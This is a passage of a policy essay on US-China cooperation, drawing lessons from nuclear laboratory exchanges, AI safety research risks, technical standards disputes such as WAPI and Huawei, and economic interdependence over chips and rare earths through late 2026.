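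The two groups of scientists therefore knew each other fairly well by the end of 1994. But the State Department confined the new exchange programme to nonproliferation and safeguards, the measures that track nuclear material and keep it out of weapons. Officials from six agencies supervised the laboratories. According to Hecker, most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. His laboratory lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists as a result. On this account, political caution limited contact, which made it harder to share anything complex.

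Washington also had stronger reasons to help Russia. The Soviet collapse had left weapons, nuclear material and scientists in a country in turmoil. Hecker expected similar turmoil in China's nuclear complex but did not find it. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and China only 45. The Americans therefore worked with the Russians as peers, whereas China clearly had more to learn. A government worried about relative gains might have helped Russia and refused China even if its engineers had known both equally well.

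RAND reports that American policymakers also feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. If a lock halves the risk from each weapon but the army then keeps three times as many ready to fire, the total risk rises by half.

Hecker has a stake in this account, because he had proposed the broader programme that officials cut down. He also agrees with part of Ding's theory, since he wanted to begin with basic science to build the trust needed for more sensitive work. But four cases are too few to separate Ding's explanation from the others, because the complexity of the technology, the contact between engineers, the gap in knowledge and the urgency of the danger all varied together. The United States was also the supplier every time, so the cases don't show when China would help a rival.

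The American exchange with China became a better test in 1999, when political relations turned bad but the engineers already knew each other well.

### What the Cox report ended

In 1998 a US House committee led by Christopher Cox began investigating whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. It later turned to the nuclear laboratories, and concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. In March 1999 *The New York Times* published a story about alleged spying at Los Alamos, and the exchange between the weapons laboratories stopped.

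A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah was more measured that April. It found that China had obtained classified information by espionage, which had probably sped up its weapons work. But it thought China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American warheads. The panel also pointed out that contact between laboratories could help with safety and nonproliferation, and recommended that the value of such contact be assessed separately. Hecker says that the government, and Congress especially, ignored this advice. American agencies strongly discouraged contact with the Chinese, and Beijing broke off all contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years.

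By 2004 scientists on both sides wanted to resume their cooperation. Hu Side, who had headed the Chinese academy, told Hecker that his superior, General Qian Shaojun, needed a letter from a senior American official stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, the American official in charge of the weapons laboratories, favoured resuming, but he could get the Bush administration to agree only to "legal", not to "beneficial". The wording mattered to the Chinese scientists because the Cox report had persuaded many people in China, including some of their own relatives, that the scientists owed their achievements to spying. The Obama administration didn't put the phrase in writing either, and the weapons laboratories never resumed the programme.

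The engineers' earlier contact made them willing to cooperate, but it could not overcome the political damage. Such contact may be necessary for sharing complex safety technology, as Ding argues, but the Chinese case suggests that it is not enough.

Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes was more successful. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese teams improved the protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities. In 2011 the two governments agreed to establish a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security near Beijing, which opened in March 2016. China trains its own specialists and others from the region there. Hecker believes the weapons complex also benefited, because it could learn from the civilian institutes. However, he concedes that Americans do not know how much it adopted, because they lost direct contact with it.

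Hecker also thinks that Chinese visitors were more interested in how Americans ran laboratories and did research than in particular facts about weapons. China has since rebuilt its academy on the American model, and he judges it competitive with the American laboratories in most of the technologies for maintaining warheads without testing them. He mentions this to show that China did not rely mainly on theft, but it also supports the officials who wanted to limit contact. The tacit knowledge that engineers need for complex safety technology includes general research skills, which the recipient can also use for weapons.

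Contact did not guarantee openness either. During the week that Hecker's group spent at the academy in October 1994, the academy's scientists carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur to demonstrate principles for more advanced warheads. Hecker did not know about the test at the time.

### Talks between experts

The two governments no longer work together on nuclear security, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a non-profit organisation in Washington, blames on strategic competition. Experts still meet in a Track II dialogue, in which participants do not formally represent their governments. There have been several rounds since 2018. NTI and two Chinese organisations, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the State Nuclear Security Technology Center, held the latest on 28 and 29 July 2026 at the Center of Excellence.

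In a commentary on the dialogue, NTI writes that the experts still agree on a lot. That is encouraging, but NTI helps to run the talks, and people who choose to attend are probably more open to cooperation than the officials who stay away. Hecker cites a 2020 review by Brad Roberts of nuclear dialogues that some officials attended. Roberts found that the dialogues improved each side's understanding of the other's doctrine and terms, but did not lead to lasting changes in policy or reduce mistrust much.

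Even so, talks can persuade a rival that a danger exists. When Hecker first raised nuclear terrorism with Chinese colleagues in 2004, they replied that it wasn't a problem in China. He needed several visits and workshops to change their minds, and the Chinese authorities then worked closely with American agencies to secure nuclear sites before the Olympics. Such persuasion may be an important use of early talks about AI, because a government that doesn't take a risk seriously has no reason to accept help with it.

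### Four risks in four kinds of AI safety work

Bucknall and colleagues examined what a state could lose by cooperating with a rival on AI safety research. The work might advance the frontier of AI in general, including dangerous abilities. It might help the rival more than the state itself, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival a way to cause harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They considered these risks in four areas:

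| Area | Advancing the frontier | Helping the rival more | Exposing secrets | Opening a way to sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely when it only confirms a claim | Avoidable if both sides already know what is being checked | Details of chips and data centres | Hidden flaws that let a cheat pass |
| Protocols | Unlikely, as they record existing knowledge | Minimal | Little, outside sensitive topics | No direct access to AI systems |
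| Infrastructure | Possible, as tools have many uses | Less likely to go unnoticed on a shared system | Details of national infrastructure | Hidden flaws or misuse of computing power |
| Evaluation | Mostly indirect | Ways to draw out a model's full abilities | Knowledge of cyberattacks or weapons | Access to the models being tested |

They judged verification and protocols to be the easier areas. Protocols are agreed procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident or rules about what a developer should do if a model proves dangerous. Two governments risk little by writing down what both already know. The main danger is political, because each may try to shape the document to suit its own industry.

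Verification is less risky than evaluation because a verifier only confirms or refutes a claim the developer has already made, such as that a model was trained on a particular dataset. An evaluator looks for new information, such as what data went into the model. The parties can also limit what a verifier sees, as the Open Skies Treaty did by allowing only agreed sensors.

Sharing evaluations can reveal more. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers try to get its best performance, and the methods that work may also make it more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which was first used to get better answers and is now built into some models. A demanding test of a dangerous ability can also show developers how close they are to achieving it.

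This framework measures only risk, and the safest work may not be the most useful. A shared definition of an incident would help governments compare reports, but it would not give either of them a new way to control a model. Verification could achieve more, because an agreement on AI may depend on it, but it also carries serious risks, as the table shows. To check computing hardware, engineers may need detailed knowledge of the rival's chips. An inspector counting chips in a data centre may also learn how its security works. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make it harder to keep a flaw hidden.

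Joint development matters most for verification, because each side has to trust the finished tool and a government will doubt a device designed entirely by its rival. But these tools are at an early stage. Mathematical methods for proving that software behaves as intended do not yet work well for language models, and methods for checking how much computing power a developer has used are new.

### RAND's more cautious view

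RAND would rather avoid technical cooperation and focus on areas such as risk management and incident reporting. It therefore agrees with Bucknall and colleagues about protocols, but its reasoning would exclude much verification research.

RAND gives examples of three ways safety research can improve capability. First, the same method can serve safety and other goals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, can be used to discourage harmful answers or to make a model follow Chinese Communist Party ideology. Second, a developer can repurpose a safety tool, for example by using a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Third, research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which could help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips.

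RAND also warns that better "seatbelts and brakes" could lead China to "drive faster and more dangerously", much like the earlier fear about Pakistan. An army might leave an unreliable system out of its weapons, but install a somewhat safer one that can still fail in a crisis.

One reply is that China's skilled researchers will discover most of these methods for themselves. RAND accepts that this is partly true, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. However, fast progress could also make it dangerous for Chinese developers to go a few months without a good safety method.

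RAND supports engaging with Chinese experts because it thinks future cooperation might depend on starting now, even if the two sides only meet and repeat what they already agree on. It also expects the United States to learn from the contact. When RAND was writing in January 2025, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing how such a scheme might work.

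### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A state can more easily share a technology that only makes a rival's weapons or software safer than one that also improves the rival's whole AI industry. A permissive action link, for example, helps prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon without making the weapon more powerful. But the human feedback that makes a chatbot safer can also make it a better product, so an American company that shared its methods might be helping a Chinese competitor. AI safety includes both kinds of technology, so a single policy for all of it would probably be too strict in some areas and too loose in others.

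The other important difference is who owns the knowledge. Los Alamos belongs to the American government, and in July 1994 a letter from the State Department was enough to authorise its exchange with China. A similar letter would not release safety methods that belong to AI companies. But a company might have good commercial reasons to publish a method voluntarily, since it suffers when another developer's accident frightens customers or regulators.

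Loral and Hughes, the satellite companies Cox originally investigated, may be a better guide to AI than the locks are. Both had launched American satellites on Chinese rockets. According to later accusations, China gained a "significant benefit" in making its rockets, and by extension its missiles, more reliable. The United States charged both companies with violating arms export rules. Loral paid a $14 million fine in 2002, and Hughes was fined $32 million. Help that prevented a rocket from failing was useful for both safety and weapons. Lawyers at an AI company could reasonably worry about the same problem if its engineers helped a Chinese developer make a model more dependable.

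Ding's distinction between simple and complex technology is also useful for AI safety. An instruction to test a model for a particular danger before release is like an early lock, because a developer can follow it without meeting whoever proposed it. A device that verifies the use of advanced chips is more like a later lock, because engineers on both sides would have to explain their hardware and make sure the other side had not hidden a flaw. If Ding is right, governments that discourage scientific contact today are making cooperation on complex safety technology harder later.

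### Joint work on AI safety

The joint American-Chinese work that Bucknall and colleagues described in 2025 was mainly scientific papers and talks. Besides the co-authored safety papers, the best-known effort is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track II series in which Western and Chinese scientists meet and issue consensus statements. At a meeting in Venice, the participants identified verification as a possible subject for joint research. Such statements usefully list what scientists on both sides consider acceptable, but they don't commit any company or government to do the research.

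Both countries also took part in the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a British-led review of existing research. Its interim version, published in May 2024, involved 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. This work falls under protocols in Bucknall and colleagues' framework. It has the advantages they describe because the contributors could assess published evidence without giving one another access to their laboratories.

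Organizations in China and elsewhere have already written parallel documents on AI safety that could support further cooperation. A research institute under China's industry ministry has published safety commitments signed by several leading Chinese developers, and companies elsewhere have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a Chinese industry alliance have each produced a framework for managing AI risks. Experts could compare these documents and look for common definitions without exchanging any unpublished research.

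## How rivalry affects technical standards

Experts who compare safety frameworks and look for common definitions are doing what engineers do when they write technical standards. A technical standard is a published specification for how to build a product, test it or manage a process. The Wi-Fi standard, for example, lets a laptop from Shenzhen work with a router in Ohio. Companies usually adopt standards voluntarily, although governments can make them compulsory.

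*Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (Baron and Kanevskaia, 2023) describes several kinds of organisation that write standards for digital technology. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national bodies, which mainly represent industry in their countries. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, also has national delegations, but these represent governments. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which wrote the Wi-Fi standard, is an association of individual professionals. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet protocols, is a looser group of experts. In the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the standards for mobile networks, companies take part through regional organisations.

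Companies compete hard in standards meetings. A patent can become more valuable if a standard includes the technology it covers, and a specification that suits a company's existing products gives it an advantage.

### Agreeing on one standard

Suppose the United States and China each choose between an American and a Chinese design for wireless equipment. In each cell, the first number is the value to the United States and the second is the value to China:

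| | China uses the American design | China uses the Chinese design |
|---|---|---|
| US uses the American design | 10, 7 | 4, 4 |
| US uses the Chinese design | 1, 1 | 7, 10 |

Both countries do better sharing either standard than using separate ones, but each prefers its own design. If China expects the United States to keep the American design, its payoff is 7 if it joins and only 4 if it holds out, so it joins. Once they share a standard, neither gains by leaving. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, secret cheating is pointless, because a company that departs from the standard makes products that don't work with anyone else's. Cooperation on standards therefore needs much less trust and inspection than a limit on weapons. The hard part, as Fearon emphasised, is agreeing on terms.

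Rivalry can still produce a split if each government fears that the other's design would let spies into its networks. If that fear lowers the value of adopting the other's design from 7 to 3, each does better with its own design whatever the other does, and they end up with 4 each. The United States could still buy China's agreement. For example, if it gave up 2 in licence fees and both countries used the American design, the United States would get 8 and China 5.

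Concern about relative gains can also split standards. In Grieco's formula, China values a common American standard at 7 − 3k, where k measures its sensitivity to gaps in gains, so it prefers a split once k exceeds 1. A split is also more likely when compatibility matters little, because countries then lose almost nothing by using separate standards.

A country that proposes its design late has a weaker position. If the rest of the world already uses the American design, the United States might get a payoff of 8 from keeping it even if China refuses to join, but only 7 from switching to China's. The United States would then keep its design whatever China did, and China could only adopt that design or use its own.

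### China's own standards for Wi-Fi and 3G

In 2003, China announced that all wireless networking equipment sold in the country would have to use WAPI, a Chinese security standard, instead of the one in Wi-Fi. Foreign firms would have had to work with one of about two dozen Chinese companies to get the technology, according to *China's WAPI Policy* (Cromer, 2005). Beijing cited security concerns, but Cromer found it unclear whether WAPI was any safer.

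China's mandate for its WAPI wireless standard was due to take effect in June 2004. That April, after talks with American trade officials, China postponed it indefinitely (Converge Digest, *China Backs Down on Wireless Authentication Standard*, 2004). China also failed to get WAPI recognised by ISO. Ding (2025), in *U.S.-China economic interdependence has not declined — it has standardized!*, attributes the rejection to China's decision to bypass the IEEE group responsible for Wi-Fi. WAPI's developers had also kept its encryption method unpublished until two months before the vote. Ding thinks China abandoned the mandate partly because its own companies had become committed to Wi-Fi.

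The split did not disappear completely. According to Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin's *Strategic technology competition revisited*, WAPI remains compulsory in Chinese government departments and other sensitive institutions. Fear of foreign surveillance is strongest there, and compatibility with the outside world probably matters less.

LeidenAsiaCentre's *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies* (2021) notes that China's 3G mobile standard, TD-SCDMA, was never widely adopted abroad. *The Rise of China in Technology Standards*, a report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, found that foreign firms owned most of the patents in it. But the report still described such standards as a useful trade tool. Licence fees on foreign technology reduce Chinese exporters' profits, and a company with an alternative can presumably bargain for lower fees even if it never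 uses the alternative.

A later dispute gives some support to the institutionalists. China had promoted its own specification for security chips to compete with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), an international design, but in 2015 it voted to make a new version of TPM an ISO/IEC standard. A security expert at an American company told Ding that foreign firms repeatedly cited this vote when resisting Chinese attempts to make the domestic specification compulsory. The vote may therefore have made it harder for Beijing to reverse its position, although the evidence for this is one person's recollection. The number of Chinese companies approved to supply TPM chips rose from two in 2013 to seven in 2024.

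### Huawei and the standards meetings

The American government disrupted standards work in 2019 while trying to restrict a single company. On 16 May the Commerce Department put the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei and 68 affiliates on its Entity List. American companies then needed a licence to send them anything covered by the export rules, including technical information. IEEE (2019) warned members that even an email or a conversation could count as a transfer, and that violators could go to prison.

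On 22 May 2019, IEEE stopped employees of the listed companies from editing or reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision on 2 June, after protests from Chinese scientists and clarification from the American government (South China Morning Post, *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process*, 2019). IEEE's new guidance also let these employees join technical email discussions that the public could read.

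The law behind the limits on journal reviewers also affected standards organisations. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) argued that the rules did not cover open meetings that used public information, according to RCR Wireless' *Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions* (2019). RCR Wireless also reported that some industry consortia were more cautious, either suspending Huawei or keeping it out of technical work.

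The Commerce Department needed four attempts to fix the problem, which its 2024 rule in the Federal Register (2024) describes:

| Date | What companies could do without a special licence | What remained a problem |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Work with Huawei on 5G standards | The permission was temporary |
| June 2020 | Share low-level technology with Huawei in a standards organisation | Other listed companies attended the same meetings |
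| September 2022 | Share it with many other listed organisations | More than 400 organisations fell under different provisions |
| July 2024 | Share it in any work on a standard that is public or will be | More advanced technology still needs a licence |

American companies stopped sharing information in some international standards bodies for fear of breaking the law. One organisation told the department that its lawyers would probably forbid it to attend any meeting where a listed company might be present. Standards bodies also became less willing to meet in the United States. Another respondent warned that companies shut out of the process might not disclose the security flaws they found. The department concluded that losing American influence over standards was a much greater threat to national security than releasing low-level technology.

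Like the life scientists who gave up Chinese partners, the American companies mainly feared their own government, and this fear, rather than distrust of Huawei's engineers, kept them away from meetings. However, much of the evidence comes from organisations that wanted looser rules, and the department did not count the meetings the companies missed.

The restrictions also changed who had influence. Chen's *Who steps into the void?* tracked the proposals that 67 companies outside the dispute made at 535 meetings of 3GPP. These companies gained influence if they had the technical ability to replace Huawei or its former partners, or if they could connect the two groups. A government that disrupts its own companies' work with a rival may therefore give influence to companies in third countries.

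### Whether China has captured the standards bodies

Many people in Washington worry that Chinese companies have too much influence over technical standards. According to *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?* (Mueller and Yoo, 2023), the prevailing view is that Beijing wants to remove liberal and democratic values from the internet's technical design. The usual example is New IP, an internet architecture that Chinese engineers proposed at the ITU in 2019. *If the U.S. Doesn't Set Global Tech Standards, China Will* (Tews and Hogg, 2025) calls it a system designed for surveillance and censorship.

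Some evidence from the ITU supports this concern. Baron and Kanevskaia cite studies showing that Chinese participants have submitted many proposals there and hold a growing share of leadership positions. People affiliated with Huawei have chaired the ITU's study group on multimedia and its groups working on AI. Governments have more influence at the ITU than in engineers' associations, so it is a natural place for a state to promote a design that engineers elsewhere would reject.

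But New IP failed, and Tews and Hogg say China shelved it because Western governments objected. Ding adds that Huawei began to describe New IP as a complement to existing protocols and acknowledged that the IETF was the natural place to study it. A country that intended to replace the existing system would have had little reason to accept that system's authority.

Figures from other bodies also suggest that China's influence has limits. Baron and Kanevskaia found that Chinese attendance had risen at 3GPP, the IETF and the IEEE's Wi-Fi group, but Westerners were still a clear majority. Chinese participants also made up a smaller share of working-group chairs than of attendees. Huawei, however, had become the first company to send the most attendees to all three bodies. It was also hiring many people with experience in standards work, the best predictor of who later becomes a chair, so its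 influence could grow even if everyone follows the rules.

The Carnegie Endowment (2021) examined comments that 15 American organisations, mainly industry associations, had sent to a government study. Most did not think that China was manipulating the standards bodies, but they did think that its mobilisation threatened American competitiveness. *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023) warns that the United States could also damage the standards system by overreacting. The Huawei case supports this warning, since the American restrictions drove American companies away from standards work.

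Ding looked for a national split in the authorship of 3,555 IETF documents published from 2010 to 2024. Two authors who worked for the same organisation had about four times the odds of writing together, but having employers based in the same country made no clear difference. This is good evidence that authors did not form two national camps over the whole period, but weaker evidence about the years since 2019, because the estimate combines all 15 years. The study also classifies people by their employer's headquarters, so an American engineer at Huawei counts as Chinese. Ding presents the work as an early draft.

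### The joint committee on AI

ISO and IEC created a joint committee for AI standards, JTC 1/SC 42, in 2017. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The organisation has to assign responsibilities, assess risks and review whether its controls work, and it can pay an independent auditor to certify that it complies. Another standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines common terms.

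According to ISO, by December 2020 the committee had 31 participating countries and 16 observers, had published 6 standards and was working on 22 more. The United States has considerable influence over how the committee runs. ANSI provides the secretariat, and the chair, Wael Diab, is due to serve until the end of 2027.

The committee's records contain few signs of a breakdown. At its October 2024 meeting in Versailles, it passed its resolutions unanimously unless the record noted otherwise (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). When its parent committee, JTC 1, met in Chengdu, China, in November 2025, American, Japanese and British delegates questioned Yu Yuntao, the Chinese chair of a committee on brain-computer interfaces, about the scope of his committee, and he answered them, SESEC reported. In May 2026, JTC 1 met in São Paulo and planned a report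 on resource-efficient software with help from SC 42's experts (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

These records suggest that neither country had withdrawn by mid-2026, but they cannot show whether participation had changed. A country could stay while sending fewer experts or less useful proposals. Detecting a change would require counting the American and Chinese experts who attended each year, and how many proposals each country submitted and got accepted.

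Zhu and colleagues report that Chinese proposals meet more scepticism in international standards bodies than they used to. China has responded by promoting its standards to developing countries and encouraging companies to spread them through open-source AI. If enough developers build on a Chinese model, its formats could become a standard without a committee vote. Zhu and colleagues think China's weaknesses in basic AI research still limit this strategy.

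### Why standards are more robust than joint research

Standards work has probably withstood the rivalry better than joint research. The Commerce Department repeatedly loosened its rules to bring American companies back to standards meetings, even though it was restricting Huawei more generally. Scientists received no comparable help after the investigations of 2018. One reason is that a country suffers quickly and visibly when it stays away from standards meetings. Other countries finish the standard without it, and its exporters must build products to a specification they did not help write. Companies can explain this loss to officials in terms of sales, whereas a scientist who gives up a joint paper can rarely prove what it would have been worth.

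Participants can also often contribute to a standard without giving away their most valuable technology, because everyone can read the finished document. A joint research project is more likely to involve unpublished results or teach a partner new skills. A high k is therefore less of an obstacle to standards, though participants still fight over whose patents a standard includes.

However, AI standards may be less robust than Wi-Fi because many have little to do with compatibility. An American chatbot works just as well if a Chinese developer follows a different procedure for managing risk. In the payoff table, separate standards might then be worth 8 to each country instead of 4, and neither would adopt the other's. A protocol that lets AI agents from different companies exchange messages would be more like Wi-Fi, since each company would lose customers if its agents could not use it.

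Mobile networks suggest that a partial split is more likely than a complete one. *Will there be a 7G?* (2026) predicts that the next generation, 6G, will keep a common technical standard, but that regions will differ over radio frequencies, security requirements and which suppliers they trust. Countries that share the 5G standard already disagree about suppliers. Huawei's engineers helped write that standard, but several Western countries ban its 5G equipment.

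## Whether economic interdependence restrains AI rivalry

Countries that ban Huawei's equipment may pay more for their mobile networks, because fewer suppliers compete for the work. Liberal theorists expect such costs to restrain the United States and China, because either would lose sales and invite retaliation if it cut the other off.

Suppose a new limit on chip exports is worth 5 to Washington, while Chinese retaliation would cost it 20. Washington does better to hold back if it thinks retaliation is more than 25 per cent likely. But retaliation would also hurt China. If the limit costs China 6 and retaliating would cost it 12, China loses by retaliating even if Washington is certain to withdraw the limit in response. Washington can work this out, so the threat does not deter it. The same threat would be credible against a harsher measure that cost China 30. Interdependence can therefore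 prevent a complete break while allowing a series of smaller restrictions. China might still retaliate against a small restriction to discourage the next, as players do in repeated games, but it would bear the losses immediately.

### Sensitivity and vulnerability

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Keohane and the political scientist Joseph Nye distinguished two ways of depending on another country. Sensitivity is how much a disruption harms a country before it changes its policies, and vulnerability is how much harm remains after it has adjusted. In their example, two countries that import the same share of their oil may be equally sensitive to a price rise, but if only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable.

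The two can favour different sides. Here are some invented costs for a break in trade:

| | First year | Each later year | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| China loses American chips | 10 | 3 | 22 |
| The United States loses Chinese magnets | 6 | 5 | 26 |

China is more sensitive in this example because its AI companies lose computing power immediately. But the United States is more vulnerable, because building new mines and refineries takes longer than it takes Chinese companies to find other chips. The United States therefore has the advantage in a one-year dispute. By the end of the third year each country has lost 16, and after that China has the advantage.

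Market shares are mainly a guide to sensitivity, meaning the harm a cutoff would do before other countries could adjust. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites US Geological Survey estimates that in 2025 China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony. A gallium ban would clearly hurt at first, but how much it would hurt in five years depends on how fast other countries could start producing gallium, which China's present share does not show.

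Chinese companies have already adjusted to American chip controls by renting computing power abroad, which has made China less vulnerable to the controls than it first seemed. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in those countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, The Straits Times reports.

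### Whether trade prevents conflict

Political scientists have tested the liberal argument mostly on military conflict. In *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that between 1950 and 1985, pairs of states that traded more relative to the size of their economies had fewer militarised disputes, which include threats and displays of force as well as fighting. For each pair, Oneal and Russett used the trade figure for the less dependent state, because that state is freer to start a fight.

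Katherine Barbieri reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Economic Interdependence* (1996). She studied the years from 1870 to 1938 and found that extensive trade ties made militarised disputes more likely.

The studies disagree partly because they measure interdependence differently. Oneal and Russett divided trade between two countries by each country's gross domestic product (GDP), while Barbieri divided it by each country's total trade. Suppose two countries each have a GDP of 1,000, and each trades 20 with the other and 20 with the rest of the world. Trade between them is 2 per cent of each country's GDP but half of its total trade. Barbieri's measure would rate them as highly interdependent, although ending that trade would cost them only a small part of their income. The studies also cover different periods, and Barbieri's includes the First World War, which broke out among major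 trading partners.

Causation is also hard to establish, because states trade less with countries they expect to fight. In *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (2004), Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny estimated the effects in both directions together and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010) that trade did reduce conflict once the model properly accounted for countries' size and the distance between them.

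Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) shifted attention from trade to economic development, open financial markets and similar interests between governments as causes of peace. In earlier work with Quan Li and Charles Boehmer, he had suggested that financial markets might help governments learn how determined their rivals are without fighting. Threatening a rival frightens investors, so a leader who accepts the economic loss shows that the threat is serious. This resembles Kydd's costly signals, except that it communicates resolve instead of good intentions.

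On balance, this research gives liberals some support, but it is of little use for understanding rivalry over technology because it is about militarised disputes, and an export ban does not count as one. Trade could keep the United States and China from fighting even if they restricted each other's access to chips and minerals for decades.

Dale Copeland identified another gap in *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996). Figures for present trade omit what leaders expect to happen to it, and he argued that expectations matter more. In a simplified version of his theory, a dependent state values a trading relationship at

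pB − (1 − p)C

where p is the chance that trade continues, B is the benefit if it does and C is the cost of losing it. With B at 10 and C at 8, the relationship is worth 8.2 to a state that is 90 per cent confident of continued trade, but −2.6 to a state that is only 30 per cent confident. Both may be trading the same amount today. The pessimistic state has less to lose from a conflict and may want one before its position gets worse. Copeland later applied the theory to Japan, which depended on American oil and attacked the United States in 1941 after Washington cut off the supply.

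By this reasoning, large chip sales will do little to restrain Beijing if it expects Washington to ban them soon. A smaller trade that both governments expected to last might do more.

### Hubs as weapons

Interdependence can also give a state the means to hurt its rival. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed this argument in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They observed that many economic networks concentrate around a few hubs, partly because new users gain most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or deny others access to it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

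Their examples include SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use for international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist finance. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Iran traded very little with the United States directly, so a measure of trade between the two countries would not have shown Iran's dependence on SWIFT.

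Farrell and Newman's argument weakens the liberal argument without refuting it. A state that controls a hub may still hesitate to use it against a rival that controls another, and each use gives other states a reason to build alternatives.

The AI supply chain has several hubs. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The Dutch government, lobbied by the United States, has kept those machines out of China since 2019. The United States also claims authority over many chips made abroad, under a rule that covers products made with American technology or equipment. Its power over chip supply therefore depends partly on its own law and partly on allies' consent, as Western export controls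 did during the Cold War.

China's main source of leverage is earlier in the supply chain, where it dominates the mining and refining of rare earths. Manufacturers use rare earths to make magnets for electric motors, weapons and industrial machinery. A magnet shortage would not shut down a data centre, so China's leverage comes mostly from the harm a shortage would do to other American industries.

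### From chip controls to a truce

Both countries have used these hubs against each other:

| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced chips and the equipment to make them | |
| October 2023 | Tightens the restrictions | |
| December 2024 | Tightens them again | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Announces tariffs on most of the world | Controls exports of seven rare earths |
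| October–November 2025 | Agrees to a truce | Expands its rare-earth controls, then suspends the expansion for a year |
| December 2025 | Agrees to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China | |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips | Extends its suspensions into January 2027 |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, has said their purpose is military. It described the 2022 and 2023 rules as limiting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. In December 2024 it issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which extended American authority over products made abroad. China's ban on critical mineral exports came the same month, and observers widely saw it as retaliation, according to VOA's *China extends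 suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

The rare-earth controls were more effective. The Straits Times credits Chinese export controls with helping make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. In the October 2025 version, China also borrowed an American method by claiming authority over some foreign products that contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a truce that lowered tariffs and suspended the newest controls for a year.

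China extended that suspension of its rare-earth controls before it ran out. Bessent announced on 23 September 2026 that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027 instead of ending on 10 November (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry confirmed the new date for the rare-earth controls on 9 November. On 24 November, it extended a separate suspension, of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, from 27 November to 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that this did not eliminate the controls. Exporters still need licences, and China still prohibits sales to American military users.

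The truce also left room for American chips. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than those it had been allowed to offer China, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026 Bessent described a "paucity" of H200 orders, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Mint, although a simple shortage of chips in China should have led to many. He attributed the paucity to Chinese efforts to develop competing chips. Renting may have been another reason, because a company that can use newer Nvidia chips in Malaysia has less need to import older ones.

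### The remote-access rule

The American rule of November 2026 makes that kind of renting much harder. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

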